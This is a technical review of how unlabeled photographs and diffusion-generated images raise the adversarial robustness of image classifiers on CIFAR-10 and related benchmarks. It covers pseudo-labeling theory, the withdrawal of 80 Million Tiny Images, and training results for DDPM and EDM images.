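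The CIFAR-10 test images come from the same collection as the extra images, so the extra images could include copies of them, which would inflate the test scores. Before selecting any images, Carmon and colleagues discarded those within a certain Euclidean distance of a test image, corresponding to a typical difference of 36 brightness levels per colour value. This removed about 13.5 million images, far more than could be true copies of the 10,000 test images. Because the distance is measured pixel by pixel, this filter can still miss a copy that is slightly shifted.

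In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) drew on the same collection but compared pictures by GIST, a numerical summary of a scene's layout, and removed about a million near-copies. In an earlier version, they removed only exact duplicates, and robust accuracy was 0.5 to 2 points higher. Near-copies can therefore inflate the results, but by much less than the total gain.

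### One label can be enough

Schmidt and colleagues proved a lower bound on the number of examples that robustness requires in the Gaussian model. Carmon and colleagues and Uesato and colleagues each proved that not all of these examples need labels.

Both proofs use a simple form of self-training. The average of yx over the labeled examples gives a first linear classifier, which assigns a pseudo-label ỹ to each unlabeled example. The average of ỹx over the unlabeled examples then gives the final weights. In the theorem by Uesato and colleagues, one labeled example and a number of unlabeled examples proportional to ε²√d are enough to reach a robust error of at most 1% with high probability. A fully labeled training set also needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d.

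Carmon and colleagues allowed for noisier data, in which it takes n₀ labeled examples to bring the clean error down to one-third. If d is large enough relative to n₀, those n₀ labels give an expected robust error of at most 0.1% when the number of unlabeled examples satisfies

$$\tilde n \;\ge\; 288\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{n_0 d}$$

Their bound for fully labeled data is the same except that 4 replaces 288. Missing labels therefore increase the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor, however large d is.

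Wrong pseudo-labels do limited harm because they cancel only part of the signal from the correct ones. An example with the right label contributes the class mean μ plus noise to the average, and one with the wrong label contributes −μ plus noise. If a share q of the labels is wrong at random, the average contains (1 − 2q)μ instead of μ, with the same amount of noise. Rescaling the weights does not change a linear classifier's predictions, so ñ such examples help about as much as (1 − 2q)²ñ correctly labeled ones.

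In the earlier example with 10,000 coordinates, 100 training examples with 20% wrong labels are as useful as 36 correctly labeled ones, and the robust error is still practically zero. With 40% wrong labels, they are only as useful as four, and the robust error is 71%. But 2,500 examples with 40% wrong labels are as useful as 100 correctly labeled ones. A real classifier's mistakes depend on the noise in each example rather than being random, and the proofs have to allow for this. Carmon and colleagues' proof requires only about 58% of the pseudo-labels to be right.

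Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, reached a similar result without pseudo-labels. They looked for the direction in which the unlabeled examples vary most, which is close to the line through the two class means, and then used one labeled example to determine which end of the line belongs to class +1. Their theorem requires more unlabeled examples, a number proportional to d instead of √d.

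### Why inputs matter more than labels

TRADES separates errors under attack into ordinary mistakes and unstable predictions. Only the ordinary mistakes depend on the correct labels, so Zhai and colleagues proposed using labeled images to reduce them and unlabeled images to make predictions more stable. Instability usually causes more errors than ordinary mistakes do, and for the network from Mądry and colleagues it caused more than three times as many.

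Uesato and colleagues compared three methods to test how much stability alone could help. The "online targets" method penalizes changes in the network's own predictions on unlabeled images and uses no pseudo-labels. The "fixed targets" method is nearly the same as robust self-training, but uses the loss from Mądry and colleagues instead of TRADES. The third method, UAT++, combines the two and worked best.

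They kept the labels of 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and treated 32,000 others as unlabeled. Training on the labeled images alone gave 32.5% robust accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack. UAT++ reached 54.1%, and training with the true labels of all 36,000 images reached 55.5%. Adding the 32,000 images without labels therefore gave about 94% of the gain from adding them with labels. The paper reports a share above 95%, apparently because it divides the accuracies instead of the gains. With only 1,000 labels, robust accuracy was 47.7%.

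SVHN gave similar results. Carmon and colleagues started with 73,000 labeled images of house numbers and added 531,000 more without their labels, which raised robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 from 75.3% to 86.0%. Using the true labels for the added images gave 86.4%. Only 1.6% of the pseudo-labels were wrong, so this was an easy test of label noise.

Uesato and colleagues ran a harder test on CIFAR-10, with 4,000 true labels and 16,000 pseudo-labels. When they replaced labels with random wrong ones, robust accuracy hardly changed until 20% were wrong, and it fell by less than ten points when half were wrong. A 50% error rate is less severe with ten classes than with two, because the correct class is still about nine times as common as any single wrong one. Mistakes from a poorly trained classifier did slightly more harm than random ones, probably because they follow a pattern that the new network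 can learn. Even when 48% of the labels were wrong in this way, robust accuracy was 6.3 points higher than without the unlabeled images. But in ordinary training, each additional percentage point of such errors lowered clean accuracy by 0.78 points. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025) also reports negligible differences between true labels and pseudo-labels.

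Still, stability is only part of the explanation. A network that gives every image the same prediction is perfectly stable but useless. When Uesato and colleagues used neither fixed pseudo-labels nor a frozen copy of the network as the target, the network learned to rate all ten classes equally likely on unlabeled images. Their working version with online targets gained 12.9 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 21.6 for UAT++. Carmon and colleagues' test of a stability penalty without pseudo-labels on their 500,000 photographs reached 56.5% robust accuracy, compared with 62.5% for robust self-training. Pseudo-labels that are 96% accurate are a better target than the less accurate predictions of a network still learning to be robust.

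The other two groups did not add new photographs to CIFAR-10, so their experiments don't show how much external data can help. Zhai and colleagues removed labels from some of the training images and, at every step, treated the current network's predictions as correct. *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data* (Najafi, Maeda and colleagues, 2019) also removed labels, but replaced them with soft labels, which split each image's label among several classes according to an adversarial loss.

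### The size of the gain

The robust self-training model from Carmon and colleagues has 59.53% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES model, which had a slightly larger network. Adding the same unlabeled photographs to ordinary training raised clean accuracy only from 96.0% to 96.4% and left robust accuracy at zero. The Gaussian model predicts this kind of difference between the gains in robust and ordinary training.

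Carmon and colleagues also measured certified accuracy, the share of images for which a mathematical argument rules out any successful attack within the budget. They used randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, adding the unlabeled photographs raised certified accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8%. Weak attacks cannot explain that gain, because certified accuracy is not measured by running attacks.

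Gowal and colleagues made the most thorough comparison a year later. The table shows their results against a combination of strong attacks. The first row uses plain adversarial training, and the others add TRADES, weight averaging and the Swish activation function.

| Dataset, attack and network | Clean, original images | Clean, with photographs | Robust, original images | Robust, with photographs |
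|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, WRN-28-10 | 84.85% | 90.93% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, WRN-70-16 | 85.29% | 91.10% | 57.14% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, WRN-70-16 | 90.90% | 94.74% | 74.45% | 80.45% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, WRN-70-16 | 60.86% | 69.15% | 30.67% | 37.70% |

Robust accuracy rose by six to nine points in every row, far more than the variation of about 0.25 points between runs. Gowal and colleagues tuned the batch size and training length separately for the two kinds of training set, so a small part of the gain may come from that tuning rather than the photographs. Clean accuracy also rose, by four to eight points. On these benchmarks, extra data recovers some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training, although the theoretical examples with very strong attacks might suggest otherwise.

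A larger network can make better use of the extra photographs. Uesato and colleagues found that their 34-layer network, when trained on so much data, had low robust accuracy even on its training images. Replacing it with a 106-layer network raised robust test accuracy from 53.35% to 56.30%.

### Robust overfitting and weight averaging

The photographs also counter robust overfitting. When Carmon and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 alone, its robust accuracy fell late in training and ended at 50.8%. Early stopping, with training settings from the TRADES paper, gave 54.1%. With the photographs, robust accuracy did not fall late in training, and it reached 62.5% under the same attack. Of the 11.7-point gain, 8.4 points are an improvement over the early-stopped model. Cutout and MixUp had not improved on early stopping without weight averaging.

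Very long training can still lower the score. Gowal and colleagues reached 58.41% after 400 epochs with the photographs but 56.98% after 800, although they used early stopping in both cases. Half of each batch came from the original 50,000 images, so a full 800-epoch run would show the network each of those about 400 times and each new photograph about 40 times. Some overfitting to the original images could explain the drop.

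Weight averaging also helps when the extra photographs are used, but by less. In the same experiments, it raised robust accuracy from 58.41% to 59.14%, about half the gain it brought on CIFAR-10 alone. The best decay rate was 0.995. At 0.999, averaging lowered robust accuracy to 57.16%.

### How relevant must the photographs be?

In the Gaussian model, an irrelevant example adds noise but no information about μ. Carmon and colleagues proved that if only a share α of the unlabeled examples is relevant, self-training needs about 1/α² times as many in total as it would if all were relevant. If half are relevant, it needs about four times as many.

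They tested this on CIFAR-10 by replacing part of their selection with random pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, keeping the total at 500,000. Robust accuracy improved almost as much with 80% of the selected pictures as with all of them, and still improved noticeably with 50%. Using only random pictures barely raised robust accuracy but did not lower it. Certified accuracy was more sensitive, and was lower than with no extra data when selected pictures made up 20% or less of the set.

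Even carefully selected images help less than images from the benchmark itself. When Uesato and colleagues took their 32,000 unlabeled images from the larger collection instead of CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 54.1% to 48.6%.

Relevance also limits how many photographs are useful, because a larger set has to include less suitable ones. Uesato and colleagues got higher robust accuracy with 200,000 photographs than with 100,000, but with 500,000 it dropped from 53.35% to 48.99%. They attributed the drop to irrelevant pictures. Their selection also ran out of candidates for some classes, so they filled those classes with duplicates.

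Gowal and colleagues selected pictures the same way as Carmon and colleagues but did not see this drop. Their robust accuracy was 57.29% with 200,000 pictures, 59.12% with 500,000 and 58.89% with a million. The last two scores are too close to show that the larger set is worse. With the million pictures, robust accuracy rose 1.32 points when the extra pictures made up 70% of each batch instead of half, so part of the apparent limit came from the training settings.

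Choosing images well may matter more than having many. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* grouped images by a network's internal features and used the groups to choose a subset. With one million generated images, training on 10% to 20% of them gave about the same robustness as training on all of them.

### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

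On 29 June 2020, Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and Bill Freeman, the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images, apologized for its contents and took it offline, Fox News reported that week. Abeba Birhane, a doctoral student in Dublin, had found racist and misogynistic slurs among its labels, according to Science Foundation Ireland's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020). The creators had taken their search words automatically from WordNet, a database of English words, without screening them.

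In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), the creators said they did not try to clean the collection because it was too large to check by hand and the pictures were so small that people could have trouble recognizing offensive content. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had hosted the collection, asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. Some robustness papers still relied on it, including those by Gowal and colleagues later in 2020 and by Rebuffi and colleagues in 2021.

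Even before the withdrawal, the method was limited by the supply of suitable photographs. CIFAR-10 was drawn from a collection of similar pictures more than a thousand times its size, but few other datasets have such a source. Carmon and colleagues thought that even this collection held little more than 500,000 relevant pictures. External photographs also make training methods harder to compare, because a higher score may reflect better data. These problems gave researchers reason to try generative models, which can produce new images after training only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

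## How can a generator trained on the same images add robustness?

In 2021, two research groups raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by six to nine points with computer-generated training images. Their best image generator was trained only on the same 50,000 images as the classifiers.

A generator's output depends only on its training images and random numbers. The data processing inequality, a basic rule of information theory, implies that this output cannot contain more information about the world than the training images do. A learner that extracted all the useful information from the 50,000 training images would therefore gain nothing from a million generated ones. Since generated images do improve robustness, adversarial training must leave some of that information unused, and the generator must somehow supply it.

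### How a diffusion model makes an image

The most useful generator in these experiments was the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), published in 2020. It learns to remove noise. In training, a program takes a real image x₀ and mixes it with random noise z:

$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,z$$

The number a_t falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at step 1,000, when almost nothing of the image remains. A neural network learns to predict z from x_t and t by minimizing the squared error.

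To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise. It uses the network to estimate the noise, removes a small part of it, adds a little fresh noise and repeats until a clean picture remains. In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021), Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues shortened the process to 250 steps but still needed about a day on four graphics cards to make a million CIFAR-10-sized images. This DDPM does not use class labels, so its images need pseudo-labels.

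A diffusion model makes new images only because its network does not perfectly minimize the loss on its training set. If it did, its estimate of the clean version of a noisy image x_t would be a weighted average of the training images, with the largest weights on those that best match x_t. As the noise shrinks, almost all the weight would move to a single training image, and the program would output a copy of it.

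### The first experiments

In March 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues compared DDPM with two other generators, BigGAN and VDVAE. BigGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes images and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images into codes and to turn random codes into images. All three learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set, and each generated a million images.

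Without generated images, a WRN-28-10 had 54.44% robust accuracy. It reached 55.51% with VDVAE images, 55.99% with BigGAN images and 60.73% with DDPM images. A WRN-70-16 reached 63.58% with DDPM images and 64.20% when Rebuffi and colleagues also used CutMix. On the WRN-28-10, adding CutMix to the DDPM images did not change robust accuracy.

The 500,000 additional photographs gave the WRN-28-10 a robust accuracy of 63.05%. The DDPM images provided about three-quarters of the photographs' gain in robust accuracy (6.3 of 8.6 points), but only a third of their gain in clean accuracy (1.7 of 5.1 points). Generated images seem to help mainly with robustness, which fits the information argument, because new photographs also show what other cats and trucks look like and so should help with any classification task.

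Later in 2021, the same group extended the comparison in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 for 2,000 epochs with 100 million DDPM images and reached 66.10% robust accuracy. This was slightly above the 65.87% of the best RobustBench model trained with photographs, although that model had far fewer extra images. It was below the 66.56% that Rebuffi and colleagues reached with photographs and CutMix.

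Sehwag and colleagues independently used ten million DDPM images to train a WRN-34-10. The model had 60.6% robust accuracy, compared with 53.1% for the original TRADES model. Certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 reached 66.2%, higher than the 63.8% that Carmon and colleagues achieved with photographs.

Once the generator is trained, the classifier can be trained without the original images. Sehwag and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on a million DDPM images alone, and it reached 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 48.7% for the same network trained on the 50,000 real images.

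### When would generated images be as good as real ones?

Gowal and colleagues showed that training a classifier of any size on generated images leads to the lowest possible robust error on real ones if two conditions hold. The classifier that assigns the pseudo-labels must label every realistic image correctly, and the generator must produce each image with exactly the probability it has in the real world. The result is almost true by definition, since training on generated images is then the same problem as training on real ones.

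For a classifier with unlimited capacity, Gowal and colleagues replaced the second condition with two weaker ones:

- The generator must not produce adversarial examples for the labeling classifier.
- The generator must have some chance, however small, of producing images close to any realistic image.

A classifier with unlimited capacity can correctly classify every generated image and every image within the perturbation budget around it. If the generated images eventually cover every region where real images lie, the classifier must also be correct in those regions. Unrealistic images do no harm, because the classifier has enough capacity to fit them as well.

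These results concern robust error, but they assume a classifier that is right about every realistic image, which nobody can learn from 50,000 examples. They also don't explain how a generator could produce images in regions that its training images don't cover. In practice, the labeling classifier was 95.68% accurate on the test set. Such high accuracy turned out to be unnecessary, since a WRN-28-10 trained on DDPM images still reached 58.15% robust accuracy with labels from a classifier that was only 74.47% accurate.

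Gowal and colleagues tested the role of network capacity by using BigGAN's images in place of real ones. They trained networks on a mixture of 1% BigGAN images and 99% unrealistic ones, then attacked the networks on new BigGAN images. When the 1% included all ten classes, the robust accuracy of a WRN-70-16 was 17.37 points higher than that of a ResNet-18. A large network can therefore learn much better than a small one from a few realistic images mixed with many unrealistic ones.

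### Blurry random images

The crude images in that test came from a very simple generator. For each class, Gowal and colleagues used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which images vary most, to reduce each of the 5,000 training images to 200 numbers. They calculated the mean and covariance of these numbers, drew random values from the matching Gaussian distribution and turned them back into pixels, which produced extremely blurry images.

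Adding a million of these Gaussian images to the training set still raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 54.44% to 55.37%. The gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance, because robust accuracy improved at every share of original images between 50% and 90%. It was highest at 80%, and below 50% the Gaussian images lowered it.

VDVAE and BigGAN are large neural networks, but their images beat the blurry ones by only 0.14 and 0.62 points.

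### Are the generated images copies?

Gowal and colleagues took 10,000 images from each generator and found each image's nearest neighbour among 10,000 training images, the 10,000 test images and the other images from the same generator. They measured distance using the responses of Inception, a network trained on ImageNet. If a generator matched the real distribution, about a third of the nearest neighbours would come from each group.

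The table also gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common measure of how far the distribution of generated images is from that of real ones, where lower is better. Robust accuracy is for a WRN-28-10 trained on the best mix of original and generated images.

| Generator | Nearest to a training image | Nearest to a test image | Nearest to an image from the same generator | FID | Robust accuracy |
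|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.13% | 0.22% | 99.65% | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 11.97% | 12.14% | 75.89% | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 14.97% | 14.81% | 70.22% | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 44.65% | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 29.29% | 29.17% | 41.54% | 3.15 | 60.73% |

Unlike MixUp images, DDPM images were about equally close to the training and test sets. They were also varied. The nearest neighbours of the 10,000 DDPM images included 49% of all test images, compared with 52% for real training images.

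The even split does not rule out copying, because the comparison used only a fifth of the training set and could not detect copies of the other 40,000 images. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* reports a second comparison in an appendix, with distance measured by LPIPS. There, 31.20% of the DDPM images were nearest to a training image and 26.39% to a test image. With 10,000 images, that difference is too large to be chance, so DDPM images do lean towards the training set, though only slightly compared with MixUp images.

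### When robustness carries over to real images

Sehwag and colleagues distinguished two reasons why a classifier trained on generated images may be less robust on real ones: the robust generalization gap and the difference between generated and real images. A generator can supply enough images to nearly eliminate the first problem, but it introduces the second.

*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* shows how large the second problem can be. After training on a million DDPM images and no original ones, a WRN-28-10 had about 64% robust accuracy on new DDPM images and 58.43% on the CIFAR-10 test set. This drop of 5.74 points is small compared with the gap of about 50 points that can appear between training and test images when a network trains on CIFAR-10 alone. When trained on BigGAN images instead, the network had about 95% robust accuracy on new BigGAN images but only 43.34% on real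 ones. Gowal and colleagues suggested that BigGAN's images are easy because they lack variety. They had also kept only the 20% of BigGAN's images that a classifier scored highest, which probably made them even easier.

Sehwag and colleagues proved a limit on how much robustness can be lost in this way. Let Rob(h, D) be the average distance from an image in distribution D to the nearest point that classifier h gets wrong. For real images D and generated images D̃ with the same mix of classes,

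$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)\big|\;\le\;W(D,\tilde D)$$

W, the conditional Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance we can get by pairing every real image with a generated image of the same class.

The proof considers an attacker who starts from a real image. The attacker can fool the classifier by moving to the paired generated image and then making the smallest change that fools the classifier there. The distance from the real image to the final image is at most the sum of the lengths of these two moves. Averaging over all pairs gives one half of the inequality, and swapping the real and generated images gives the other.

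The theorem is directly about robustness and holds for every classifier. But it concerns the average distance to an error, whereas robust accuracy is the share of images with no error within a fixed perturbation budget. W is also very hard to estimate from image samples, so the bound cannot predict a score for CIFAR-10.

### A better way to rank generators

To compare generators in practice, Sehwag and colleagues replaced W with a quantity they could estimate. They trained a discriminator, a network that tells real images from generated ones, while an attacker altered both kinds within a budget ε. If A(ε) is the best accuracy a discriminator can achieve under this attack, their measure is

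$$\mathrm{ARC}=\int_0^\infty\Big(A(\varepsilon)-\tfrac12\Big)\,d\varepsilon$$

When the two distributions are close, small changes are enough to make them look alike, so A(ε) falls quickly to one-half, the accuracy of guessing, and ARC is small. Sehwag and colleagues proved that ARC is at most a quarter of W.

The attack is essential to the measure because without it, a ResNet-18 could identify the images from every generator with at least 98.3% accuracy, so the scores would be too close to rank the generators well. The robust accuracy in the table for each source is that of a separate ResNet-18 trained only on a million images from that source. Every generator except DDPM is a GAN.

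| Source of training images | Robust accuracy | FID | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 53.1% | 3.17 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 real images) | 48.7% | – | – |
| StyleGAN | 45.0% | 2.92 | 0.32 |
| WGAN-ALP | 43.5% | 12.96 | 1.09 |
| E2GAN | 39.6% | 11.26 | 1.19 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 33.7% | 4.30 | 1.30 |
| NDA | 33.4% | 12.61 | 1.43 |
| DiffBigGAN | 32.4% | 4.61 | 1.55 |

ARC ranks all seven generators correctly, which a random ranking would have a 1 in 5,040 chance of doing. FID does much worse. It rates DiffBigGAN far above WGAN-ALP, although DiffBigGAN's images led to 11 points less robust accuracy than WGAN-ALP's.

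The discriminator was less useful for choosing individual images. Sehwag and colleagues sorted six million DDPM images into ten groups by how realistic the discriminator rated them, and training on the best group gave up to four points more robust accuracy than training on the worst. But keeping the best ten million of 15 million images, instead of a random ten million, raised robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack by only 0.1 points for a ResNet-18 and 0.3 points for a WRN-34-10.

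### Assumptions can replace data

The most convincing answer is that a generator adds assumptions. The Gaussian example with 10,000 coordinates shows how this can work. There, a linear classifier trained on one data point had a robust error of 99.998%. If we fit a generator to that point and assume nothing else about the class means, its estimate of the mean is the point itself. Averaging any number of its samples only recovers that point, so the robust error stays the same.

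Now suppose the generator assumes that the coordinates within each run of ten neighbours share the same mean, which is true in this case. It can then cancel most of the noise by averaging the ten values in each run. A linear classifier trained on many of its samples typically has a robust error of about 0.4%, the same as with ten real examples. The improvement comes entirely from the assumption, which the samples would pass on to the classifier even if it were false.

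Xing, Song and Cheng, in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2022), proved such a result for linear and logistic regression under ℓ2 attacks. They split the extra robust error into a part from wrong pseudo-labels and a part from differences between generated and real inputs.

Their analysis also explains why the extra inputs matter more under attack. In ordinary linear regression, the best weights θ₀ depend only on how the output is related to the input. A model trained on endless pseudo-labeled inputs just learns to reproduce the model that made the labels, so it gains nothing. Under attack, for inputs with a Gaussian distribution of covariance Σ, the best weights are instead

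$$\theta_\varepsilon=(I+\lambda_\varepsilon\Sigma^{-1})^{-1}\theta_0$$

where I is the identity matrix and λ_ε is a positive number that depends on the attack. In a direction where the inputs have variance s, this multiplies the weight by s/(s + λ_ε). Weights in directions with little variation shrink almost to zero, because a small perturbation there can outweigh the real signal. A robust model therefore has to know how the inputs vary, and inputs without labels can provide that knowledge.

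Most of the theorems by Xing and colleagues assume that the generator is independent of the training data, so they don't explain how a generator trained on the same images could help. In one example, however, the generator learns the covariance matrix Σ from the same training data, using the assumption that coordinates far apart in order are almost uncorrelated. If this is true and there are enough dimensions relative to the number of examples, the error from the generator becomes negligible compared with the error from the labels. Standard adversarial training has no simple way to use the same assumption.

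Nobody can write down the right assumptions about photographs as a formula, but the design of a generator contains some of them. The comparison by Sehwag and colleagues supports this account. All seven generators learned from the same 50,000 images, yet robust accuracy ranged from 32.4% to 53.1%. Since the training images were the same, the difference has to come from how each generator fills the space between them.

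The choice of generator may also have brought in some information from images outside the training set. For example, Gowal and colleagues selected their BigGAN model by its FID, which is computed with a network trained on ImageNet. This is unlikely to explain much of the added robustness, since BigGAN's images hardly helped.

### Regularization and memorization

Generated images could also help simply by making the training set harder to fit, as other forms of regularization do. The best evidence for this is that Gaussian images, which contain no recognizable objects, raised robust accuracy by about one point. But DDPM images raised it by more than six points, so this kind of regularization can explain only a small part of the gain.

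Generated images may also help by keeping the network from memorizing the original ones. In the 800-epoch runs by Rebuffi and colleagues, 30% of each batch usually came from CIFAR-10. The network therefore trained on each original image about 240 times instead of 800, and on each of the million generated images only about 28 times. DDPM images prevented robust overfitting, but the same number of BigGAN or VDVAE images did not, so adding many images is not enough on its own.

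CutMix also prevents robust overfitting, and its gain on the same network was about three points. Less memorization might therefore account for up to roughly half of the 6.3-point gain from DDPM images. The two benefits seem to overlap, since adding CutMix to DDPM images gave no further gain on this network.

The pseudo-labels are a less likely source of the improvement. They pass on knowledge from an accurate ordinary classifier, but Gowal and colleagues used the same classifier to select and label the BigGAN and VDVAE images, and those images helped far less.

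### Theory from 2025 and 2026

Recent theory has mostly dealt with ordinary loss. In *Beyond Real Data*, Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2026) treat synthetic data as a regularizer. They weight real data by 1 − λ and synthetic data by λ, and derive an upper bound on ordinary test error. A larger λ makes the model less sensitive to individual real examples, but it also increases the harm from any difference between the real and synthetic distributions. The error therefore falls and then rises as λ grows. If the distributions are identical, it is best to use only synthetic data.

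The robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 follows the pattern Shidani and colleagues described, although they did not study attacks. It was 54.44% with only original images, 58.43% with only DDPM images, and 60.73% with a mixture of the two. The much less realistic Gaussian images worked best as a small share of each batch. Xing and colleagues had predicted this for robust loss in their linear models, where a poor generator can still help if its images have little weight.

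Xing's *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression* (2025) extends the analysis of generated data with pseudo-labels from linear models to two-layer neural networks, though still for regression rather than image classification.

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) warn in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* that low ordinary classification error on synthetic data doesn't guarantee low error on real data. If the synthetic distribution misses part of the real one, a sufficiently flexible classifier can be almost perfect on synthetic data and wrong about nearly everything in the missing part, even when the Wasserstein distance between the distributions is arbitrarily small. They constructed a classifier with an error of at most 0.5% on generated counterparts of ImageNet pictures but 99.25% on the real ones. Networks trained in the usual way did not behave like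 this, and those with lower error on synthetic images tended to have lower error on real ones too.

The warning is compatible with the theorem by Sehwag and colleagues, in which a small Wasserstein distance is enough, because their theorem concerns robustness. A classifier that is right about generated images but wrong about real images very close to them changes its answer over a short distance, so it is not robust on the generated images either. Adversarial training penalizes such changes within its perturbation budget. Odunlami and colleagues likewise recovered a guarantee for ordinary error by limiting how fast the classifier's output and the true label probabilities can change. How much the adversarial training penalty helps on CIFAR-10 is unknown, because it depends on whether real images lie close enough to generated ones to fall within the budget.

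## How do the amount and quality of diffusion images matter?

In 2023, better generated images and longer training raised the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without external data from 66.1% to 70.69%. Wang and colleagues replaced the DDPM images used in 2021 with images from EDM, the 2022 elucidating diffusion model, and otherwise trained much as Rebuffi and colleagues had. They also varied the number and quality of the images and the length of training, so we can estimate how much each one matters.

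### The EDM recipe

DDPM adds fresh noise at each of up to 1,000 steps, but EDM can omit it, so that each image follows a smooth path from pure noise to a clean picture. A simple sampler computes the path's direction at the current point and moves straight in that direction. EDM's sampler also computes the direction at the end of the step and moves along the average of the two. This requires running the network twice per step, but it follows the path so closely that about 20 steps are enough.

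The training recipe has five parts:

1. **Generate.** EDM learns from the CIFAR-10 training set alone. It receives a class as input, so its images need no pseudo-labels. Wang and colleagues made 500,000 images of each class, five million in all.
2. **Filter.** An ordinary WRN-28-10 with 96.15% clean accuracy scores the images, and the best 20% of each class are kept, which leaves one million. Experiments with more than a million images use them unfiltered.
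3. **Mix.** Each batch contains 30% original and 70% generated images, or usually 20% and 80% when there are more than a million generated images. An epoch is still 50,000 images, so adding generated images does not make it longer.
4. **Train.** The loss is TRADES with β = 5 and a ten-step PGD attack. The only augmentations are pad-and-crop and flips. Label smoothing spreads a tenth of each label's probability evenly over all classes.
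5. **Average.** The weight average has a decay rate of τ = 0.995 and so spans about 200 steps. That is two epochs with batches of 512 images and eight with batches of 2,048.

The table compares the best results with the earlier records on RobustBench. All the models are WRN-70-16 networks, and the new ones were trained for 2,000 epochs with 50 million generated images.

| Dataset and attack | Robust, earlier best without external data | Robust, earlier best with external data | Robust, EDM | Clean, EDM |
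|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 66.11% | 66.58% | 70.69% | 93.25% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 80.42% | 82.32% | 84.86% | 95.54% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 34.64% | 36.88% | 42.67% | 75.22% |

The gain is largest on CIFAR-100, at eight points over the previous best result without external data. One likely reason is that image quality improved more there. Switching from DDPM to EDM lowered the FID from 5.58 to 2.09 on CIFAR-100, but only from about 3.2 to 1.8 on CIFAR-10.

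These results took a lot of computing. At the speeds Wang and colleagues report, training the large network for 2,000 epochs takes about two weeks on eight A100 graphics cards, and generating 50 million images takes another four and a half days on four cards.

A run with much less compute gives a better idea of what EDM contributes. With one million EDM images and 400 epochs, a WRN-28-10 reached 63.35% robust accuracy. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* used 100 million DDPM images and 2,000 epochs to reach 63.38% with the same type of network. Clean accuracy was higher with EDM, at 91.12% compared with 87.50%.

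### Number of images and length of training

To test the effect of quantity, Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs with different numbers of generated images. Batches had 512 images, 30% of them original. Each epoch therefore drew 35,000 generated images, and a whole run drew 14 million. The second column shows this total divided by the number of generated images available.

| Generated images | Average uses of each | Clean, best | Robust, best | Robust, final |
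|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.55% | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 280 | 86.15% | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 140 | 88.20% | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 70 | 89.71% | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 28 | 90.76% | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 14 | 91.13% | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 2.8 | 91.15% | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 10 million | 1.4 | 91.25% | 64.19% | 64.28% |
| 20 million | 0.7 | 91.17% | 64.27% | 64.16% |
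| 50 million | 0.28 | 91.24% | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting gradually disappeared as the number of generated images grew. With no generated images, robust accuracy fell nine points after its peak. It fell five points with 100,000 images and did not fall with 500,000. Adding images also raised the peak.

The first million images added nine points of robust accuracy, but the next 49 million added only 1.2. Part of the reason is that the network never saw many of the images in the largest sets. A run that draws 14 million images can use at most 70% of a set of 20 million and 28% of a set of 50 million. Enlarging the set beyond 14 million can only reduce the few repeats in a run. The difference between 64.27% and 64.53% could easily be due to chance, since five runs with a million images had a standard deviation of 0.12 points.

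Unused images cannot explain why the curve is already so flat between one and five million, where the network saw nearly all of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that a WRN-28-10 is too small to take advantage of so much data. But the same network became much more robust when they trained it for longer on 20 million images:

| Epochs | Generated images drawn | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 16 million | 91.27% | 63.69% |
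| 800 | 32 million | 92.08% | 65.66% |
| 1,200 | 48 million | 92.43% | 66.31% |
| 1,600 | 64 million | 92.51% | 67.14% |
| 2,000 | 80 million | 92.41% | 67.22% |
| 2,400 | 96 million | 92.58% | 67.31% |

The network therefore still had spare capacity at 400 epochs and needed longer training. Capacity may become the limit later, since the last 800 epochs added only 0.17 points. Without generated images, longer training had not helped.

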